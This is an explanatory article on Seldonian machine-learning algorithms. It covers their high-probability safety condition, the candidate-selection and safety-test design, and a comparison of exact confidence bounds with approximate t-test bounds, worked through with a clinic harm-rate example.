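# Seldonian algorithms: exact and approximate safety guarantees, and what happens when data are reused

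## What a Seldonian algorithm guarantees and how the standard design works

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that keeps the probability of returning an unsafe solution at or below a level its user chooses. The user also defines "unsafe". A "solution" is whatever the training produces: a classifier that screens loan applications, a line that predicts students' grades, or a policy that sets insulin doses. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, set out the framework in *Science* in 2019. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Philip Thomas, the lead author, explained in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that Asimov's laws of robotics require certainty that no human will come to harm, and that robots freeze because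 they can never have it. Seldon, he said, solves this problem by reasoning about safety in probabilities.

In ordinary machine learning, the designer fixes a set of possible solutions, Θ, and an objective f, such as predictive accuracy, and the algorithm searches Θ for the solution with the highest f. A user who wants to rule something out has to build that into Θ or f, and doing so well takes knowledge the user rarely has. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated job applicants in two equally large groups, A and B. Least-squares regression predicts each applicant's aptitude, on a scale from −3 to 3, from the quality of the résumé alone, without using the applicant's group. Across 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants each, the average prediction error differed between the groups by 0.67 points, in favour of B. More data would not help, because the line that fits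 an infinite data set has the same gap. Adding a penalty for the gap to the objective shrinks it, but the user then has to choose the penalty's weight. Thomas and colleagues found that a weight of about 4.9 brought the average gap down to 0.1, but they could find that number only because they had simulated the whole population. A Seldonian algorithm instead takes the limit of 0.1 itself as an input, together with a probability.

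### The condition

For a single constraint, the algorithm a has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data set, and a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns after training on D. The constraint function g is the user's measure of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that a solution is unsafe when g is above zero. δ is the highest probability of returning an unsafe solution that the user will accept. A Seldonian algorithm meets the condition without relying on false assumptions. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it meets the condition only approximately because it relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average follows a normal distribution exactly.

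Suppose a clinic sorts incoming cases by a fixed rule and wants a learning algorithm to find a better one. The clinic can tell from its records which past cases would have led to harm under any proposed rule. It will adopt a new rule if that rule's harm rate is at most 10%, and it accepts a 5% chance of adopting one that exceeds this limit. So g(θ) is the harm rate of rule θ minus 0.10, and δ is 0.05.

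The 10% limits how often a rule may do harm, while the 5% limits how often the algorithm may return a rule that does harm more often than that. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) draw this distinction carefully in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. A rule's harm rate doesn't depend on what data anyone has collected, and the user may never learn it. A designer can, however, control how the algorithm behaves when it has only data to go on.

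The data set is the only random thing in the condition. A given rule has a fixed harm rate, which either exceeds 10% or doesn't. But a different sample of cases could have led the algorithm to return a different rule, so whether the returned rule is safe depends on chance. Imagine 1,000 clinics that each draw their own cases from the same population and run the same algorithm. Under the condition, at most about 50 of them would end up with a rule whose harm rate exceeds 10%. For the one real clinic, the 95% applies to the procedure that produced its rule. Thomas and colleagues compare this to "probably approximately correct" guarantees in learning theory, which also hold with high probability over the draw of the training data.

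A limit on average harm would be a different guarantee. If half of the clinics got a rule with a 4% harm rate and half got one with a 14% rate, the average would be 9%, which is under the limit, even though half of the returned rules were unsafe. The Seldonian condition would not allow this, but it doesn't limit how harmful the unsafe 5% may be. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and finds that neither strictly dominates the other. High-probability bounds are more conservative, but they protect against the worst outcomes.

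Users can set several constraints, each with its own g and δ. The condition then applies to each constraint separately, so with two constraints, each with a δ of 5%, the chance of breaking at least one can reach 10%. A user who wants both to hold with 95% probability can combine them into a single g that is zero when both hold and one when either fails.

### Why confidence in each solution is not enough

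An algorithm can't guarantee safety simply by working out which solutions are safe with 95% confidence and returning the best of them. The standard design is built to avoid the problem with this simpler method.

Read literally, the recipe refers to the probability that a particular solution is safe, which is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which. It therefore has to be a statement about belief: given these data, the evidence that θ is safe is strong enough that it would be misleading at most 5% of the time. This is sensible for one solution, but it becomes a problem when the algorithm applies it to many solutions and then picks among those that qualify.

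Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, give the smallest case. Suppose the search covers just two solutions, both unsafe, and tests both on the same data. Each test wrongly approves its solution with probability at most δ. The algorithm errs if either test does, so its error rate can be as large as 2δ, or 10% for the clinic. With |Θ| solutions the same reasoning (Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound) gives a ceiling of

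min(1, δ|Θ|).

At δ = 5%, the upper bound on the failure probability reaches 100% with only twenty solutions, and linear regression chooses among infinitely many lines. The failure probability reaches that bound only if no data set gives a wrong test result for more than one solution. If the twenty tests erred independently, the probability would be about 64%, still far above the requested 5%.

The objective can make this worse, because the algorithm returns the qualifying solution with the highest f. If the unsafe solutions perform best, a single false approval anywhere in Θ is enough to make the algorithm return an unsafe solution, even when safe ones also qualified.

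Thomas and colleagues therefore constrain the algorithm rather than the solutions. Before anyone applies the algorithm, its designer has to show that the whole procedure of searching, comparing and choosing returns an unsafe solution with probability at most δ. This moves work from the user to the designer. The user needs to be able to state g but does not need to know its value for any solution.

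### Split, select, test

Seldonian algorithms usually meet the condition by testing only one solution, on data they have not yet used. UMass Amherst researchers warn in *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* that people often mistake this design for "the" Seldonian algorithm, when it is one simple example of the class. Most later work has still kept the design, including the open-source software that Hoag, Kostas and colleagues describe in *Seldonian Toolkit*.

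The algorithm first divides the data into candidate data and safety data. In the 2015 paper, one fifth of the data was candidate data and four fifths was safety data, and the regression algorithms of 2017 and 2019 used the same split.

Candidate selection then uses the candidate data to pick a single solution, the candidate. It could simply pick the one with the best objective value, but such a solution will often fail the test that follows, and the algorithm would return nothing. So the search looks for the best solution among those it predicts will pass. In the version based on Student's t-test, a common approximate method, a solution θ counts as likely to pass if

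(mean of ĝ on candidate data) + 2 × t × (standard deviation of ĝ on candidate data) / √(number of safety cases) ≤ 0.

Here ĝ stands for the case-by-case estimates of g, and t is a multiplier that depends on δ and the number of safety cases. The mean and standard deviation have to come from the candidate data, because the search is allowed to use only those data. The sample size comes from the safety data, because the aim is to predict the result of a test that will use that many cases.

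Only the selection step uses the factor of 2, because its search compares many solutions on the same candidate data and tends to favour those that look safer on that data than they are. UMass Amherst's tutorial calls the doubling "a hack" and reports that without it the selection step tends to be overconfident when the objective and the constraint conflict. More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to be helpful subject to a limit on harmfulness, and inflates the bound differently. Its selection step adds two margins, one for the size of the training batch and one for the number of safety cases, and multiplies them by 4 and 2, values chosen because they worked well in experiments.

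If the search finds no solution that is predicted to pass the safety test, the 2015 algorithm proposes the one with the best predicted bound. Thomas and colleagues also noticed that with few data, the search tended to find a solution that seemed certain to pass but then failed. To address this, they restricted the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and chose the proportions by cross-validation within the candidate data.

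The safety test comes last and computes an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate from the safety data alone. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

The framework defines NSF as safe by setting g(NSF) ≤ 0. (The 2017 preprint reverses the inequality, evidently by mistake.) The reason is that most of the intended applications already have a fallback, such as the clinic's old rule or a doctor's existing insulin settings, which stays in place after an NSF. Thomas and colleagues concede that the formulation may not be viable where no such fallback exists and someone still has to make a new decision.

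An algorithm can return NSF because there are too few data for the confidence the user asked for, or because the user asked for something impossible. For example, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* points out that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The output looks the same in both cases, but more data would help only in the first.

### Why the design is valid

The proof is short. Write θc for the candidate and U for the upper bound that the safety test computes.

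1. Hold the candidate data fixed. Candidate selection then yields one particular θc, and g(θc) is one particular number, though an unknown one.
2. The safety data are independent of the candidate data, so they are a fresh sample for judging θc, exactly as if someone had named θc before collecting them. A valid confidence bound therefore falls below g(θc) with probability at most δ.
3. An unsafe return requires that g(θc) > 0 and U ≤ 0. Together these imply U < g(θc), which happens with probability at most δ.
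4. NSF never counts as unsafe. Since the limit of δ holds for every possible set of candidate data, it also holds on average over them, and so Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ.

The guarantee holds whether the algorithm chose θc by training a neural network, by guessing, or by using the doubled bound above, because none of these steps depends on how θc was chosen. The designers could therefore use a heuristic in candidate selection, since a bad forecast there leads to more NSFs but doesn't push the error rate above its limit.

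Step 2 of the argument needs the split. In their version of the proof, Chittepu and colleagues use independence to claim that each safety case gives an unbiased estimate of g(θc). The claim fails if the safety data influence the choice of θc. Suppose the clinic has twenty candidate rules, all unsafe, each with a true harm rate of 11%. On 800 fresh cases, any one of them will show a rate of about 11%, give or take a point. But if the clinic picks the rule that looks best on those same 800 cases, that rule will show a rate of about 9% on average (assuming the rules' harms fall on different cases independently), which is under the limit. This rate is too low because the clinic chose the rule for its low rate on those cases.

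The condition limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe solution across all runs, including those that end in NSF. It doesn't limit the share of unsafe solutions among those that pass. If candidate selection proposed only unsafe rules, the test would let through at most 5 in 100 of them and the algorithm would satisfy the condition, but every rule that any clinic received would be unsafe. So passing the test doesn't mean that a rule is safe with 95% probability.

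In another respect, the design does better than the condition requires. Under the condition, harm rates of 10.1% and 40% are equally unsafe, but a rule with the higher rate is far less likely to pass the test. Among unsafe rules, only those just over the 10% limit have a real chance of passing. Even a rule with a 20% harm rate would need an observed rate of 10% or less on the 800 safety cases, about seven standard deviations below its true rate.

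A valid algorithm can still be useless. One that ignores its data and always returns NSF satisfies every constraint at every δ. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the objective, which should give such an algorithm a low score. A Seldonian algorithm is useful to the extent that it often returns good solutions with a practical amount of data, and the proof does not establish that it will.

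### Origins

The split design predates the name "Seldonian". Philip Thomas developed it with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research for reinforcement learning, where a solution is a policy for choosing a sequence of actions. One of their test cases was digital marketing. The user of their 2015 algorithm chose a minimum for the policy's expected performance and a value for δ, and the algorithm returned a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ.

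Thomas and colleagues called an algorithm "safe" if this guarantee assumed only that the environment fits a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions and does not change how it works over time. They called it "semi-safe" if the guarantee needed one more assumption, which was false but reasonable. The same algorithm was safe when it used a bound that holds for any distribution of outcomes, and semi-safe when it used Student's t-test or the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data.

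The 2017 preprint generalized this by letting the user choose a g that measures something other than poor performance, such as the frequency of dangerously low blood sugar. It also replaced the terms "safe" and "semi-safe" with "Seldonian" and "quasi-Seldonian". The *Science* paper, which the journal first received in November 2016, added classification algorithms that can enforce several definitions of fairness. According to its acknowledgements, this line of research began in work with Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* lists a 2022 paper with a machine-checked proof of some of the safety components in the reinforcement-learning versions.

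### Sixty harms in 800 cases

The clinic has records of 1,000 cases. The algorithm uses 200 of them to select a candidate rule and keeps the other 800 for the safety test. The candidate rule would have led to harm in 60 of those 800 cases, or 7.5%.

The observed harm rate of 7.5% is below 10%, but the clinic can't adopt the rule for that reason alone, since a rule with a true harm rate somewhat above 10% might also show 60 harms by chance. The safety test adds a margin to the 7.5%, and the rule passes only if the total is at most 10%, so the margin can be at most 2.5 percentage points. Whether it is that small depends on the kind of bound the clinic uses. An exact bound has an error rate of at most δ at every sample size, under checkable assumptions, such as that every outcome lies within a known range. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of this kind. An approximate bound, such as the one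 from Student's t-test, has an error rate that is only close to δ, usually because it relies on large samples, but its margin is often much narrower.

It also matters whether the 800 cases had been used before. If they played no part in choosing the candidate, step 2 of the proof applies and the margin can be interpreted as intended. If the clinic had already tested three other rules on them, or had adjusted the candidate after looking at the results, the same 60 harms would be weaker evidence, and the clinic would need fresh cases or a correction for the reuse. Reusing data can push the error rate above δ even when the bound is exact, while an approximate bound on fresh data may have an error rate very close to its nominal 5%. For any claimed guarantee, the exactness of the bound and the freshness of the data therefore need to be checked separately.

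## The case for exact guarantees

The clinic asked for at most a 5% chance of adopting a rule that harms more than 10% of cases. If its safety test uses Student's t-test, that limit holds only if the average of its 800 outcomes follows a normal distribution. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, point out that this is strictly false at every finite sample size unless the outcomes themselves are normal, which yes-or-no records of harm never are. The size of the error depends on the population, especially on its rare and severe outcomes, about which the data provide the least information. The true chance may therefore exceed 5% by an amount the clinic can't calculate. The main argument for exact bounds is that a limit that depends on an uncheckable assumption is not the limit the user asked for.

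The extra amount can be large. Suppose a smaller clinic has 30 safety cases, a harm limit of 0.5% and a candidate rule that harms 1% of patients. In 74% of samples, none of the 30 cases shows any harm, so the observed harm rate and the standard deviation are both zero. Because the t-test's margin is a multiple of the standard deviation, the upper bound is also zero and the rule passes. The algorithm therefore returns an unsafe rule 74% of the time, and when it does, the clinic sees no sign of a problem in its 30 cases.

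*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) measured the same failure by enumerating every possible sample of outcomes limited to the values 0, ½ and 1. For the least favourable distribution tried, the t-test's "95%" interval contained the true mean in only 6% of samples of five, 12% of samples of ten and 31% of samples of thirty. These figures match a population in which 79 in 80 outcomes are identical. The finest step on the paper's grid of distributions is 1 in 80, so a finer grid would give even lower figures.

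A sensible statistician wouldn't run a t-test on 30 cases in which no harm occurred, but then the protection comes from the statistician's judgement. Thomas and colleagues designed the Seldonian framework for users who may lack that judgement, and an exact bound doesn't require it.

### The rule against relabelling

In the supplement to the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues say that designers should not turn a quasi-Seldonian algorithm into a Seldonian one by attaching a condition that may fail on the problems where people will probably use it. Every approximate method is exact on problems where its assumption holds, so without this rule a designer could keep the t-test, restrict the algorithm to problems with normally distributed averages, and call the result Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues use this same example, since the average is only approximately normal on real problems.

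Without such a rule the distinction would disappear, because any algorithm satisfies its guarantee under a sufficiently convenient assumption. According to the supplement, designers should instead state their false assumptions openly, because hidden ones could make an algorithm irresponsible to use. The t-test version of the supplement's regression algorithm begins with an "Assumptions" line stating that the measured gap between groups is treated as normally distributed.

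Exact bounds also require what the supplement calls "minor verifiable assumptions". These are usually independence, which the t-test also requires, and a known range. The clinic knows that each case counts as 0 or 1 because it records cases that way, so no future case can fall outside that range. A designer can also enforce a range by clipping a model's predictions or capping a scale, but cannot enforce the t-test's assumption that the average is normally distributed.

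### Hoeffding's inequality

The best-known exact bound comes from Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. For m independent outcomes, each within a range of width b, the upper bound on the true mean is

U = (observed mean) + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The proof limits how often the observed mean falls short of the true mean μ by t or more. Multiply each outcome's shortfall by a positive number λ, add the results up and take the exponential of the sum. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with a small average can only rarely be large, so it is enough to limit the average of this exponential. Independence turns that average into a product of m factors, one for each outcome. The range comes in at this point. An exponential curve bends upwards, so moving an outcome's probability out to the two ends of its range, while keeping its mean, can only increase its factor. The worst distribution therefore sits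 entirely on the two end points, and for that one the factor is at most e^(λ²b²/8). With the best choice of λ this gives

Pr(μ − observed mean ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2mt²/b²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives the margin in the formula for U. The result holds for any distribution with range b because the proof covers the worst case.

The bound is wide because its margin depends on the range of possible outcomes, not on how much they vary. The margin is the same for a harm rate of 50%, where the standard deviation is 0.5, as for one of 7.5%, where it is about 0.26.

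### Non-discriminatory linear regression

Thomas and colleagues based their first fully Seldonian algorithm, non-discriminatory linear regression (NDLR), on this inequality. NDLR handles the job-applicant problem, in which a line predicts aptitude from résumé quality. It keeps d(θ), the difference between the two groups' average prediction errors, within ε of zero, so g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε. The user supplies the data, δ, ε and the range b, and the algorithm runs as follows.

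1. It puts 20% of the data in D₁, for candidate selection, and 80% in D₂, for the safety test.
2. To judge a line θ on D₁, it pairs the first applicant of group A with the first of group B, the second with the second, and so on until the smaller group runs out. For each pair it subtracts one prediction error from the other. Each difference Z is an unbiased estimate of d(θ).
3. It forecasts the result of the safety test by adding a Hoeffding margin, computed for the size of D₂, to the average of Z. It does the same for −Z and keeps the larger of the two.
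4. If this forecast is at most ε, the line's score is its mean squared error. Otherwise the score is b² plus the amount by which the forecast exceeds ε. No squared error is larger than b², so a line with a failing forecast always scores worse than one with a passing forecast. Among failing lines, the score improves as the forecast gets closer to ε, which gives the search a direction to move in. The line with the lowest score becomes the candidate.
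5. It pairs the applicants in D₂ in the same way and computes Hoeffding upper bounds on the averages of Z and −Z, each at level δ/2. If the larger bound is at most ε, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF.

Pairing turns d(θ), a difference between two means, into the mean of a single variable, so that Hoeffding's inequality applies. Pairing can waste data, however. If one group makes up a tenth of the applicants, 800 safety cases give only about 80 pairs and leave about 640 applicants unused.

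Step 5 uses two bounds because |d(θ)| is not itself a mean, but it is at most ε exactly when both d(θ) and −d(θ) are. Thomas and colleagues want both bounds to hold together with probability 1 − δ, so they give each bound half of δ, and by the union bound the chance that either fails is at most δ. This is stricter than the safety test alone needs, because a given line can break the limit on only one side. If d(θ) is above ε, the algorithm can return the line only if the bound on Z fails, whether or not the bound on −Z holds. Both bounds could therefore use the full δ. At δ = 5%, halving it requires about 23% more data for the same margin.

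The supplement's pseudocode describes b in one place as the range of the variable that Hoeffding's inequality bounds, in another as a limit on the range of prediction errors, and in a third as a limit on the size of one error. The inequality requires the first. If aptitudes and predictions both lie between −3 and 3, a single error can be as large as 6, the errors span a range of 12, and the differences Z span a range of 24. A user who entered 6 would get a quarter of the required margin, and the guarantee would no longer follow.

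With b = 24, δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, the margin alone exceeds 0.1 until there are about 106,000 pairs, so D₂ needs at least 212,000 applicants even if the measured gap is zero. The experiments in the supplement required the same order of magnitude.

NDLR's method also extends to constraints that are not differences between means. One legal test of discrimination uses the ratio of the rates at which a classifier accepts two groups. The supplement's classification algorithm computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines them into an interval for g. If both intervals contain the true rates, the combined interval contains the true value of g.

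### The clinic's 60 harms

For the clinic, b is 1, m is 800 and δ is 0.05, so Hoeffding's margin is 4.3 percentage points. Adding this to the observed 7.5% gives an upper bound of 11.8%, which is above the 10% limit, so the algorithm returns NSF. At the same observed rate, the clinic would need about 2,400 safety cases to adopt the rule, three times as many as it has.

It could have used a different exact bound. Every outcome is a yes or a no, so for any supposed harm rate, the number of harms in 800 independent cases follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. Clopper and Pearson used this in 1934. Their upper bound is the harm rate U that satisfies

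Pr(at most 60 harms in 800 cases, if the harm rate is U) = δ.

If the harm rate were 10%, the probability of a count of 60 or fewer would be about 1%, so a rate of 10% is hard to reconcile with the data. The probability reaches 5% at a harm rate of about 9.2%, which is the upper bound, and the algorithm returns the rule.

Both bounds are exact, but an exact bound can fail far less often than it is allowed to. A rule can pass the Hoeffding test with up to 45 harms in 800, and the binomial test with up to 65. A rule with a harm rate barely above 10% would pass the Hoeffding test in fewer than one sample in 100,000, and the binomial test in about 4% of samples. Because the Hoeffding test kept this failure rate thousands of times below the 5% limit the clinic had asked for, it rejected a rule the clinic could have adopted.

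The clinic must choose the binomial bound before it sees the results. If it computes several bounds and keeps the lowest, its error rate can exceed δ even though each bound is valid by itself.

### Tighter bounds for other outcomes

The binomial bound works only for yes-or-no outcomes. Exam scores, costs and blood-sugar readings need a different bound, and several exact bounds improve on Hoeffding's by using more of the information in the data.

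**Empirical Bernstein bounds** use the observed spread. Bernstein's original inequality gives a narrow margin when the variance is small, but as *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) notes, the user has to know a limit on the variance beforehand, which makes it hard to use in practice. Maurer and Pontil removed this requirement in 2009 by bounding the variance from the same data. With σ̂ for the sample standard deviation, their margin is

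σ̂ √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

The range now affects only the second term, which shrinks as 1/m rather than 1/√m. With few data, that term dominates. In Abraham's comparison with 30 cases, the empirical Bernstein interval covered 85% of the range on average, compared with 47% for Hoeffding's.

**Betting bounds** come from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). In the clinic example, a gambler doubts that the harm rate is as high as 10%. She starts with one unit of money and before each case bets a quarter of what she has on "no harm", at odds that would be fair if the harm rate were 10%. A harmless case multiplies her money by about 1.028, and a harmful one by 0.75. If the harm rate is 10% or more, her money does not grow on average, so her chance of finishing with at least 20 units is at most 1 in 20. After 740 harmless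 and 60 harmful cases, she has 20.4 units. The clinic can therefore reject a harm rate of 10% or more at δ = 5%, and its rule narrowly passes.

To get the bound, we repeat this game for every possible harm rate and keep the rates at which the gambler's money stays below 1/δ. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds are special cases with particular stakes, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023). Better stakes give tighter bounds, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas choose stakes that adapt the bound to low variance and lopsided data. With poor stakes the bound is looser but still valid, as long as the gambler sets each stake before she sees the outcome. The same approach produces sequences of bounds that stay valid under repeated checks as data accumulate.

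A quarter happens to be the best constant stake for 60 harms in 800 cases, but nobody knows that in advance. The clinic could estimate the best stake from the candidate data. If the number of cases is fixed, it doesn't have to, because *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) proves a valid bound that is at least as tight as the one from the best constant stake picked in hindsight.

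**Small-sample bounds** use the fact that, for any continuous distribution, the proportions of the population below each of the m observed values behave like m numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Phan and colleagues draw such proportions at random and calculate the highest mean possible if they were the true ones, placing all the leftover probability as high as the range allows. For each draw, they repeat this calculation for every sample that ranks no higher than the observed one on a chosen score, and keep the largest result. The bound is the 95th percentile of these largest results over the random draws. With a suitable score, it is never looser than a bound Anderson published in 1969, which is never looser than Hoeffding's for δ up to 50%.

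The same paper mentioned a "little known bound" by Gaffke, from 2005, which was remarkably tight but had no proof. To compute it, one adds an imaginary outcome at the top of the range, gives all m + 1 outcomes random weights that sum to one, and takes the 95th percentile of the weighted average. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, July 2026) proved Gaffke's conjecture for every sample size. Its coauthor Philip Thomas had been working on bounds for Seldonian algorithms since 2015. A safety test that already used Gaffke's bound would have gained a proven guarantee without any change to its code.

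*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the usual normal interval as the sample grows. Gaffke's interval was also the shortest of the bounded-mean intervals in all the paper's simulations. A slightly better procedure exists, according to the same paper, but the improvement is small in typical applications. According to *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026), no valid bound that ranks samples in the same order as Gaffke's is tighter.

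Abraham's figures show that exact intervals no longer have to be much wider than approximate ones on small samples. With 30 outcomes valued 0, ½ or 1, the Gaffke interval covered 27% of the range on average and the t-test interval 25%. The gap was similarly small with five or ten outcomes. In the same comparison, the t-test interval could contain the true mean as rarely as 31% of the time, so a two-point reduction in width is a poor reason to use it.

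For the clinic's 60 harms in 800, the upper bounds at δ = 5% compare as follows.

| Exact bound | What the user must know beforehand | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | width of the range | 11.8% |
| Empirical Bernstein | width of the range | 11.1% |
| Betting, best constant stake | highest possible outcome | just under 10% |
| Gaffke | highest possible outcome | 9.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | outcomes are yes or no | 9.2% |

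The last two agree because Gaffke's bound reduces to Clopper and Pearson's on yes-or-no data. Phan and colleagues' bound does too, if the user specifies that 0 and 1 are the only possible values.

### When the range is unknown or huge

All of these bounds require some knowledge of the range, and critics can fairly ask where it comes from. Some such knowledge is necessary because the population may include an event so rare that 800 cases would almost never contain it. If nothing limits how harmful that event is, it can raise the true average harm above whatever upper bound a formula gives, while the data almost always look the same as they would without it. The lecture notes *Nonexistence Nonparametric* call a quantity "uncontrollable" when no upper bound computed from the data can hold with any fixed positive probability across all the distributions considered.

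A similar argument shows that exact bounds can be loose when the range of possible harm is known but large. Suppose that 800 cases show no harm. A rule that did the maximum harm b in just under 0.37% of cases would still produce this result more than 5% of the time, so any exact 95% upper bound on average harm must be at least 0.37% of b, whichever inequality is used. This minimum is small when harm is recorded as yes or no, but when one case could cost a million dollars, it is about $3,700 per case.

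In many applications the range is known. Rates lie between 0 and 1, for example, and grade averages between 0 and 4. The range doesn't have to be exact, because Phan and colleagues prove that overstating it loosens their bound but leaves it valid. Often only one end of the range is required, such as the greatest possible harm for an upper bound on harm, or the lowest possible performance for a lower bound on performance.

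That last point matters most in reinforcement learning, where the range can be enormous. A hospital that wants to evaluate a new treatment policy usually has records only from the old one. Importance sampling makes those records usable by reweighting them. Each record of a whole sequence of decisions, called a trajectory, has a return R, which scores how well it went. The estimate for the new policy is

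R × (probability of each action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the old one, multiplied over all steps).

Trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the old one count for more. The estimates are correct on average if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. If it didn't, the estimates are too low on average, which makes a lower bound on performance more cautious.

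The weight can become very large because it multiplies the probability ratios for every action in a trajectory. If the new policy is five times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, the weight is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how this affects safety guarantees on "mountain car", a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Returns lay between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in theory exceed a billion. The largest weighted return in 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The new policy's expected return cannot be negative, but Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703.

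They cut off the tail by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the cut-off values is also a lower bound on the true mean. The cut-off values have a range of c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies to them with c in place of b. The threshold must be low enough to avoid a huge range but high enough to preserve most of the mean. They choose c on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data it is applied to. In the mountain-car problem the best value of c was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191. Anderson's lower bound, which also requires only that the weighted returns be at least zero, was 0.055.

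The truncated bound allows the trajectories to come from several old policies, while Anderson's bound requires them all to come from one. The theorem of Vlassis and Thomas now also allows several policies, without any threshold, because it assumes only that the values are independent and nonnegative, not that they are identically distributed. In *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, Deep and colleagues (2026) also work with nonnegative values that have no upper limit.

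Cutting off the tail lowers the mean, so it can give a valid lower bound on mean harm but not a valid upper bound. For yes-or-no harms, the user can instead find a lower bound on the share of harmless outcomes and subtract it from one to get an upper bound on the share of harmful ones. For harms of unlimited size, such as financial losses, the user can cap the loss counted for each case, but the guarantee then covers only capped losses, and a catastrophic loss counts no more than one at the cap.

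The user may not guess b. Thomas and colleagues come close to guessing in their example with simulated job applicants. In the supplement, they describe the applicants' scores as lying between −3 and 3 but draw them from normal distributions, which are unbounded, and about 2% of the aptitudes in group A exceed 3. Unless the scores are clipped, no finite b is correct for NDLR on that example. Setting b to the largest loss in the records is also a guess, because the loss on the next record may be larger. Under the supplement's rule against relabelling, an algorithm that relies on such a b is quasi-Seldonian, even though it uses Hoeffding's inequality.

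## The case for approximate guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality requires a bound b on how large the loss can get, so a user who doesn't know such a bound can't validly apply it. Student's t-test doesn't need one because it estimates uncertainty from the spread of the data. This is one advantage of the approximate Seldonian algorithms that Thomas and colleagues have offered since 2015.

Thomas and colleagues offered approximate guarantees mainly because a new system might never pass an exact test. The 2015 paper describes its exact bound as free of false assumptions but "overly conservative", and the 2019 supplement adds that on some problems every Seldonian algorithm might need an impractical amount of data. When an algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), the old system stays in place, even if it harms more people than the new one would. Thomas and colleagues used only t-tests in their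 2019 reinforcement-learning algorithm because their earlier exact versions had often needed large amounts of data.

This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019. For a line that treats both groups of job applicants equally, with ε = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin shrinks to 0.1 at about 106,000 pairs, and the t-test's at about 770. Gaffke's newly proven bound would need roughly 1,100 pairs if the scores are clipped to their stated range. An exact guarantee on this problem would therefore require about 1.4 times as much data as the t-test, down from about 140 times. The argument is still strong where the range is unknown or enormous, because no exact bound avoids this problem.

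Thomas and colleagues also point to medicine, where researchers routinely rely on t-tests and bootstrap intervals even when the stakes are high. A hospital that adopts a drug based on a t-test has no obvious reason to reject a dosing rule that passed the same kind of test. But this precedent shows which risks people accept and doesn't measure how often the method errs. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, attributes the popularity of t-tests to the cost of computing in earlier decades and to professional habit. Statisticians have known since at least 1928 that the tests are inaccurate on skewed data.

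Every guarantee in this framework, exact or approximate, assumes that future cases will come from the same population as the records. The 2015 paper acknowledges that its exact guarantee is only approximate when this assumption is only roughly true, and suggests that the false assumption of normality may then be minor in comparison. The clinic example supports this. Suppose a rule's harm rate was 9.5% when the clinic collected its records but has risen to 10.5% by the time the clinic uses the rule. The exact binomial test would approve that rule in about 10% of samples, twice the rate the clinic asked for. If the population is stable, the t-test's error rate for the clinic is at most about 7%, as shown below. But the t-test also assumes a stable population, so its user is exposed to both errors, and a better formula can remove only the one caused by assuming normality.

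Thomas and colleagues say that researchers who rely on false assumptions should disclose them and try to make sure that the constraint holds at least approximately on most problems. They see quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a middle ground. They also imagine an algorithm with a weaker guarantee, that nobody could use the same data to show with high confidence that its solution was unsafe. Such an algorithm could return a solution from any amount of data, but they don't find its guarantee satisfying.

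### The t-bound

For m independent outcomes with sample standard deviation s, the upper bound on the true mean is

U = (observed mean) + t × s / √m.

The multiplier t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. At δ = 5% it is 2.13 for five outcomes, 1.70 for thirty and 1.65 for 800.

The bound fails when the true mean μ lies above U, which happens when

T = (observed mean − μ) / (s / √m)

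falls below −t. If the outcomes are normal, T follows Student's t distribution whatever the population's mean and spread, so the bound fails with probability exactly δ. The t distribution has fatter tails than the normal curve because s is itself an estimate, and the difference fades as m grows.

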